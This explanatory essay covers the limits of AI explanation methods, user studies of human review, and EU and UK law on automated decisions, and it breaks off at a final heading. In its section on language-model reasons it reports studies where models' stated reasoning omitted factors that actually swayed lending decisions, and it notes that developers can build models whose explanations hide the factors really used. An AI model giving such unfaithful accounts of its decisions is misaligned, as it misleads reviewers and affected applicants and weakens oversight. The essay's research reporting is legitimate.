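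The interventional version avoids that mistake, but it may run the model on impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Part of the explanation then depends on outputs that nobody has tested or cares about.

Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on savings. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking must change, even if no applicant has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once when inputs are correlated.

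### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusal and another counted it as a factor against it.

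To measure how much explanation methods disagree, the researchers applied six of them, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to several models. One was a neural network they had trained to predict COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about a defendant. For ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven facts by importance were negatively correlated on multiple defendants, so a fact near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple regression.

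Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things, as the −20 and −30 for the refused applicant show. Methods with similar formulas tended to agree, and on photographs LIME and SHAP gave nearly the same ranking of image regions. But people who use the results rarely treat them as answers to separate questions. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. A lender could choose whichever method gave the most convenient reasons, and a loan officer who saw only the result would not know.

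*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can make the same mistake. Earlier research cited by Günther and colleagues found that a dishonest developer can build a model whose explanations show only harmless factors and hide the factors it actually uses.

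### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

An attribution may not even show whether changing a feature would raise or lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a class of methods that includes SHAP.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose an applicant earns £20,000 and scores 40, while the baseline applicant earns £40,000 and scores 60. Income is the only input, so its share must be −20, regardless of how the model scores incomes between those two. In one model, the score rises steadily with income. In another, it first falls to 30 at £25,000 because of a quirk in the training data, then rises to 60. The applicant gets the same explanation under both models, even though a small raise would increase her score in the first and lower it in the second.

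The theorem needs these conditions:

- The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.
- When a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that bend, as neural networks do.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

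Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of beating a random guess about whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input matters at all near this case. For example, a rule that is guaranteed to recognise 70% of the models in which raising the input would raise the output cannot also be guaranteed to give false alarms on fewer than 70% of the other models.

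The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually points the wrong way. For the refused applicant in the credit example, SHAP pointed the right way for both inputs. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which only multiply and add, or to LIME, although LIME can fail for other reasons.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and a related method called Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on the images. The task was demanding because the researchers asked about modest changes to one input at a time, but a refused applicant is likely to ask the same kind of question.

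A loan applicant would get a more reliable answer about how a higher income would affect her score if the lender entered a range of higher incomes and read off the scores, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This approach takes many more model runs when many inputs can change together. In one illustration, they needed about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting whether any of ten inputs affected a model's output.

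Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a simpler set. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees unless the trees are small. A counterfactual is uninformative about smooth models in general, but becomes informative if the developer guarantees a limit on how fast the output can change. An applicant needs less than this. A counterfactual tells her that one altered application would have succeeded, which is true and useful even if it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the model. But she may generalise too far from it, for instance by assuming that an even higher income would also be enough. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers state the range of cases over which an explanation holds.

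### Heat maps

For images, an explanation is usually a heat map that colours the areas that mattered most to the output. The simplest method calculates the gradient, meaning how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often a black image, fades in the picture and adds up the gradients along the way. Grad-CAM uses the larger patterns that the network detects in its later layers, so it highlights regions rather than single pixels. Guided backpropagation works back through the network as the gradient method does but discards negative values at each step.

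In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the images, so a faithful map should change completely.

The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. Some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. People find such maps convincing because a bird's outline seems a sensible thing for a bird classifier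 to use.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the right answer, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Its failure on the original test therefore doesn't show that it always fails. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its newer method passes the original test. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map can still highlight the wrong areas.

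### What an explanation of a face match can show

Most research on explaining face recognition also uses heat maps, according to *Frequency Matters* (2025). These maps show which parts of two faces raised or lowered the similarity score. Researchers commonly test a map by blanking out the parts it highlights and measuring how quickly the score falls, which should be fast if the map is faithful. Some methods are slow, and *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that one of the best needs 2,260 runs of the network to draw a single map.

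If a map shows that the score depended mainly on a hat, a shadow or the background, the officer has a good reason to discount the match. But a map that highlights the eyes and nose gives little reason to trust the match, because people who look alike have similar eyes and noses. In Robert Dillon's case, even a perfectly faithful map might only have shown which features he shared with the man in the restaurant.

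A heat map also doesn't show how many other people in the database look as similar. Neither does a counterfactual, which would show how a face would need to change before the software stopped matching it, but not whether the match is right. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) concludes that heat maps often pick out important regions without giving forensic analysts a full explanation they can understand. *Frequency Matters* mentions systems that estimate how uncertain a match is. Such an estimate could warn an officer that a blurred photograph is poor evidence, but it would not identify a lookalike.

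### How developers use explanations

People who defend these methods usually think of developers using them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the collection and would have failed on messages from elsewhere. The test messages had the same quirk, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

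Developers can make good use of an explanation that may be wrong. They can look at hundreds of cases, form a suspicion, remove the suspect words and test the program again. If the explanation misled them, they lose a few hours of work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. A loan officer sees one explanation for one applicant and usually can't test it, so a method that serves developers well may still mislead reviewers.

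Explanation methods are easiest to defend when the user asks a precise question. "Would this applicant have passed with £5,000 more income?" and "Does the score change if we alter only the postcode?" have definite answers that anyone with access to the model can check. "Which factors mattered most?" has several defensible answers, so the user needs to know which one the software calculated.

### Reasons written by language models

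Large language models can also assess applications and give reasons in ordinary sentences. Many produce step-by-step reasoning before giving an answer. This text is often easy to follow and reads as if a careful loan officer wrote it, but it is another output of the model, not a record of the calculation behind the answer.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how well the reasons a model gives match what influenced its decision. They gave seven models lending, hiring and university admissions tasks. For each application, their software made two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or religion, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning cited that difference as a factor. They reported a hidden influence if the effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the difference in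 at most 30% of the cases where the decision had changed.

In the lending test, adding one sentence about religion led Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's reasoning for the refusal was that the applicant's debt was an insurmountable problem, and its reasoning for the approval was that good credit outweighed the debt. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it sensible.

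Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often without giving sex as a reason. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex far more often than the others, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to make its reasons more complete, although the evidence comes from only one pair of related models.

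These effects are small, so for most applicants the stated reasons may have been accurate. The loan applications were synthetic, all seven models date from 2025, and the altered versions may sometimes have differed from the originals in unintended ways. However, the software could test only the influences that another language model suggested, so it may have missed some.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a preprint, reports that language models gave more credence to information from a Black source. In explaining its answer about a report from a Black professor, one model wrote that it had made no adjustment for race, gender or profession. Readers can't check that claim from a single answer because they need to compare it with the model's answers about otherwise identical reports from other people.

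Some evidence supports reading a model's reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Emmons and others argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, so a person can learn from monitoring them. Deciding on a loan from a short form may not be hard enough to require those steps. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mayne and others, in which language models could not reliably state the smallest change that would have altered their own answers. A lender that wants to know what would have changed a decision should therefore alter the application and run it again rather than ask the model.

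## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

The first premise of the review argument is that the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. People who build explanation methods often hope that explanations will make this true. A loan officer who sees the model's reason for a refusal should then accept the refusal if the reason is good and reject it if the reason is bad. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness to the reader as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation may report exactly what led to the model's output and still leave the officer unable to say whether the applicant would repay.

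### What a study has to measure

Explanations can make a reviewer more accurate overall even though she catches fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who can't tell which ones are wrong follows 80% of them. On average, she keeps 72 right decisions and corrects 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so 74 are correct. The software then adds explanations that convince her to follow 90% of the decisions, without helping her tell which are wrong. Now she keeps 81 right decisions and corrects 1 wrong one, so 82 are correct.

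In many early studies, explanations may have improved people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which explanations had improved accuracy and found that in each one the AI alone would have done better than the people it assisted. In one study, people who classified others by income were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI, which was right 75% of the time by itself, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

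Researchers need to report results for wrong advice separately to tell whether explanations improve reviewers' judgement or only make them more likely to follow advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so participants were always right to agree. Its authors acknowledge that wrong advice might have had a different effect.

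Reviewers' satisfaction and confidence are even worse guides to whether explanations help. When Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students picture puzzles and asked for an answer at three points. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 when they saw the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A reviewer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may stop looking for other evidence.

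### A readable model and a flat with three bathrooms

Rudin proposes replacing opaque models with ones simple enough to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether reading a model helps people catch its mistakes. They asked 1,250 people in the United States to estimate the prices of flats in a New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model that multiplied a few facts about each flat by fixed weights and added the results. Some of them saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but both versions predicted the same prices for nearly all the flats, so any difference in people's estimates should have come from how the researchers presented the model.

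The last two flats were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both flats much too high. This fault was visible to people who could see the model's weights, yet on the three-bathroom flat they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see the weights. On the two-bathroom flat, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

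The readable model's one clear benefit was that people who saw the weights of the two-fact version were better at predicting its price estimates. They didn't follow it more closely on ordinary flats, even though they would have done better, on average, by copying its price.

A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. In a third, participants priced every flat before they learned that there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the flat had an unusual layout. For them, seeing the weights was almost no disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights had overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

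This result counts against the idea that faithful explanations would solve the problem, because the weights people saw were the model itself. People lacked a reason to check the number of bathrooms. Loan officers who read the same points table every day may feel less overloaded than volunteers who see it once, but they will also rarely see odd applications.

### Reasons that persuade

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations for single AI outputs on 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. The researchers also paid a bonus, and on the reviews nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

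On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlights on the words that, according to LIME, had counted most towards the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time.

That small change was the net result of two larger, opposite ones. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In terms of signal detection theory, the explanations shifted people's criterion for disagreeing with the AI but did little to improve their sensitivity to its errors. On the book reviews, however, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was 5% higher with explanations. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to distrust the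 AI.

The researchers also tried highlighting the words for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate. Doubting the AI improves accuracy only if the person can then find the right answer.

Heat maps have a similar record in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a biased model still misled clinicians who saw heat maps alongside its advice.

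An explanation can sometimes help even when the AI's answer is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* reports cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, but the person switched to the right answer after reading the AI's explanation. An obviously bad reason can alert the reader to a mistake, and an explanation may also include a fact the reader had missed.

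### Explanations that make checking cheap

One account of these mixed results starts from the effort that checking takes. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that an output contains an error she could detect. If she would lose L by letting the error through, and checking would take time and effort she values at C, she has a reason to check only when pL > C. If p is 0.05 and L is £20, a check is worth at most £1 of her effort. An explanation can help by making the output quicker or easier to check, which lowers C.

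*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports behaviour that fits this account. When a task was harder, people given explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI too much. Larger bonuses for correct work also reduced over-reliance. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. That gives employers more ways to reduce it than they would have if it were a fixed human weakness.

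Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them on paper in a minute. The two numbers don't show how a computer found them, so an explanation can let a person verify an answer without faithfully describing the model's workings. A faithful description can also fail to make the answer verifiable. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

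An explanation for a credit decline can help a loan officer catch mistakes in the model's inputs, but not mistakes in the model itself. If the stated reason is two missed payments in March, the officer can compare it with the applicant's bank statements and may find that the payments belong to someone else. If the missed payments are the applicant's own, the explanation gives the officer no way to verify the model's forecast that the applicant won't repay.

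A judge can check the number of past arrests used in a risk score against court records, but she can't check the score's forecast about next year before she decides. Even if she learns from an explanation which facts the score left out, she has no way to test whether overriding the score because of those facts is right.

Explanations are least useful for checking a face match, because even a heat map that accurately shows which parts of the image the model used can't show whose face it is. The officer has to verify the person's identity with outside evidence, such as a payment record or an alibi.

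### Law-school questions and picture puzzles

The most encouraging recent result comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty university students answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the AI's answers. The other three also saw, respectively, an explanation written by the AI, an explanation written by an expert, and the probability the AI gave to each option.

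| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI-written explanations improved both kinds of decision, which a change in willingness to agree with the AI could not do alone. The students who received them were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. But each group had only 20 students, so the rise in corrections from 27.5% to 47.5% was a rise from 22 corrected answers out of 80 to 38. The paper also prints the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, probably by mistake, so it is unclear whether the rise in corrections is statistically significant. Even with these explanations,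 students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten picture puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to work out. Without the AI, students were right 24.6% of the time. With the AI's answer, the groups were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, and nothing the researchers added to the answer made a significant difference. Students who read an AI-written explanation corrected the fewest wrong answers (16.2%), and those who saw probabilities corrected the most (37.5%). With 20 students per group, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

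An LSAT question contains the whole argument in words, so a student can compare the AI's reasons with it sentence by sentence. To check a written explanation of a picture puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The probabilities for the puzzles were also often spread over several options, whereas ChatGPT-5 frequently gave its wrong LSAT answers a very high probability.

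### Checking claims against evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to consider eight claims each, such as one that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy used to build it. An AI labelled each claim true or false, and was wrong on half of them. Participants chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. All three groups could click to open two documents containing the evidence behind the verdict.

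People accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with the first kind of explanation, 32.1% with the second and 35.5% with none. They accepted correct verdicts 76.1%, 71.4% and 72.8% of the time, respectively. All three groups could therefore distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, and the explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice.

The explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. Some participants evidently used the explanation in place of the evidence. This did no measurable harm in this study, but a reviewer who reads a summary instead of the file depends on the summary being right.

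Warren and colleagues conclude that people judged the AI well because they had access to the evidence. That may be true, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Participants could also choose "more research", an option a judge at a bail hearing seldom has. Choosing it is easier than correcting an error, because the person doesn't have to give the right answer.

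### A parole experiment with simulated explanations

An explanation can also warn people about a model's general faults. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole using profiles based on COMPAS records. Participants saw an AI recommendation in some cases, and in others they also saw a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Their accuracy was about 60% with or without the chart, and also when they had no AI recommendation.

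The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the charts from random numbers, so neither could help anyone tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. They tested whether a warning of bias makes people more independent and found no clear sign that it does. Their experiment can't show whether an informative explanation would help people catch errors.

Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on white ones. The average gap was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. But participants made only 8, 16 and 32 decisions under these conditions, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and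 14 points. The measured gaps are close to these, although the researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions.

### Arguments for and against in place of a verdict

An assistant can also give the arguments on each side and leave the decision to the person, an approach called evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the reporting of illegal posts. The 450 participants in Germany read a mock social-media feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal, and chose which provision of German criminal law each illegal post had broken. One group had an assistant that highlighted a single provision and gave a short reason. A second group had an assistant that listed arguments for and against several provisions and highlighted none. A third had no help.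 Each assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The second assistant's error was to give the strongest arguments for the wrong provision.

| Assistant | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provision with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

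The 28-point gain on wrong advice is far larger than the 4.7-point loss on right advice, which was not statistically significant. But right advice is usually much more common. If these rates held elsewhere and the AI were right with probability a, the arguments would produce more correct choices when

0.82a + 0.74(1 − a) > 0.867a + 0.46(1 − a)

or when a is below about 0.86. With a more accurate AI, the single recommendation would do better overall unless its errors were especially harmful.

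The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was a near miss, such as incitement in place of hate speech, the kind of error that misled people most. Participants also had to write their reasons for each report, and the arguments did not improve what they wrote. Someone who later audits these reasons might therefore see no difference between the two groups, even though one made far fewer mistakes.

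The second assistant both removed the highlighted answer and added opposing arguments, so either change could have produced the gain. A lender could try the same approach by giving the officer a list of facts for and against a loan, but it would first need to test whether officers did better because of the arguments or because they no longer saw "decline".

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their comparison groups. Cohen and colleagues compared LSAT answers that came with explanations to answers that came alone, so almost any useful information could help. Participants in the study of beer and book reviews could already see how confident the AI was, and the fact-checkers could see both its certainty and the evidence. An explanation adds less when people already have a good reason to doubt the output.

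The tasks also differed in how hard it was to correct an error once someone had noticed it. In the picture puzzles, a student who distrusted the AI still had to find the right panel among several, and few could do that alone. A loan officer who rejects a wrong "decline" has only one other answer to choose, so the puzzle results are weak evidence of how well officers would correct mistakes they had noticed.

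The kind of explanation matters more for reviewers. When an AI argues for a wrong answer to an LSAT question, the argument often depends on a false step that a careful reader can find. Mistakes are harder to find when the AI only highlights words. If it wrongly calls a beer review positive, it can highlight a sentence of praise that really is in the review. The evidence of the mistake is in the complaints further down, which the AI did not highlight. Giving reviewers arguments for both sides makes such omissions easier to notice.

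The reasons usually given for refusing a loan are similar to the highlighted words. If the reason is high debt, an officer can check the applicant's debt and confirm that it is high. But the explanation leaves out the savings account that would have changed the officer's mind.

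## What counts as meaningful human review in law

Reviewers often miss a model's errors even when they can read its reasons, so requiring a person to approve each output may achieve very little. Some laws therefore distinguish meaningful review from mere approval. In the European Union and Britain, this distinction affects the rights of a borrower who is refused a loan, because some of the strongest protections cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

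### What the reviewer must have and do

For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs:

- information, which means the evidence in the case and enough knowledge of the model to understand its output
- the competence to judge that evidence
- time to read it
- authority to depart from the output without suffering for it

She must also consider the case afresh, weighing the evidence and reaching a conclusion of her own.

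Europe's data protection authorities set out a similar test in guidelines from 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an organisation's staff routinely apply a score without influencing the result, the organisation is still making automated decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers oversight meaningful only if the quality of the decisions improves as a result. Many conscientious people in the face-matching tests would not meet that standard, because they were less accurate with a system's help than the system was alone. A court can more easily judge how a reviewer worked than whether such work reduces errors, a question it can leave to researchers.

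Suppose a loan officer receives 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day and approves each one after a glance at the grade. Her contract gives her the authority to override any of them, and she may have the competence, but she has only about two minutes per file and never opens the documents. Her review is not meaningful. If she had half as many files, read them all and still agreed with every recommendation, her approval rate would be the same but her review could be meaningful. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to look at how long she spent and which documents she opened.

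The employer is often more at fault than the reviewer. The EDPS describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review.

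Uber closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The Dutch case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If a contract or consent allows the decision, the person can still ask for human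 intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to let any lender avoid the article by having an officer approve the model's decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions.

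The court held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22, even though a lender gave the final answer. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, that SCHUFA had produced this one automatically, and that it significantly affected the applicant because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

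A narrower reading would have left OQ without an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank that made the decision generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court asked whether the score largely determined what happened to the applicant. A judge can answer that from the bank's records without knowing what the officer was thinking. The banks' refusal rate cannot show that staff trusted the score too much, and the same is true of the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén.

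The law is less clear when a bank calculates its own score and one of its officers approves the result. No second company is involved, so one of the court's main reasons does not apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, still read the ruling broadly. They think a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's output, even when the person responsible has full power to decide otherwise.

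### What an applicant can learn

In 2025 the CJEU decided what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a woman known as CK failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The company said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her.

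The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it reached the result. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or by listing every step of the calculation, since neither would be concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain a result on the grounds that the model is complicated.

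The court added that a national court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, a refused applicant might learn that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, though an applicant usually cannot check this. If the company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would reveal a business secret, but the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

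CK's right to an explanation covers only decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. A lender that introduces real human review may therefore owe the applicant a less detailed account of the model, even if the officer relied on its score.

### Britain's test since 2025

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person. The provisions took effect in February 2026, and similar ones cover the police.

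The loan officer who glances at each grade would probably fail this test, because the score almost entirely determines the decision. But the Act does not list what a reviewer needs. It allows ministers to specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so they could require more or less of reviewers.

Failing to provide meaningful human review also has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. British organisations may now automate most of their significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify someone.

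### The AI Act names automation bias

The EU's AI Act covers what a human overseer must be able to do, whereas the GDPR's test is whether a human took part. For high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring and policing, Article 14 requires the provider (usually the developer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

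The Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify any remote biometric identification, such as a match for an unknown person's face in a database, before anyone acts on it. This rule does not cover a border gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport. EU or national lawmakers who consider the rule disproportionate can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it, so protection may be weakest where a false match does the most harm.

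Two checks protect less than they seem to if both people are shown the same lookalike. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such a record shows that two people pressed a button, but not whether the second already knew the first one's answer.

None of these duties applies to lenders yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect in July, postponed them just before they were due to start. Under the EU AI Act's amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. Those uses include credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

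Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human reviewed the output properly, unlike CK's right under the GDPR.

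The right in Article 86 already formally applies. The amendment kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without their own dates (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), and Article 86 is one of them. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so a lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

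### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware?

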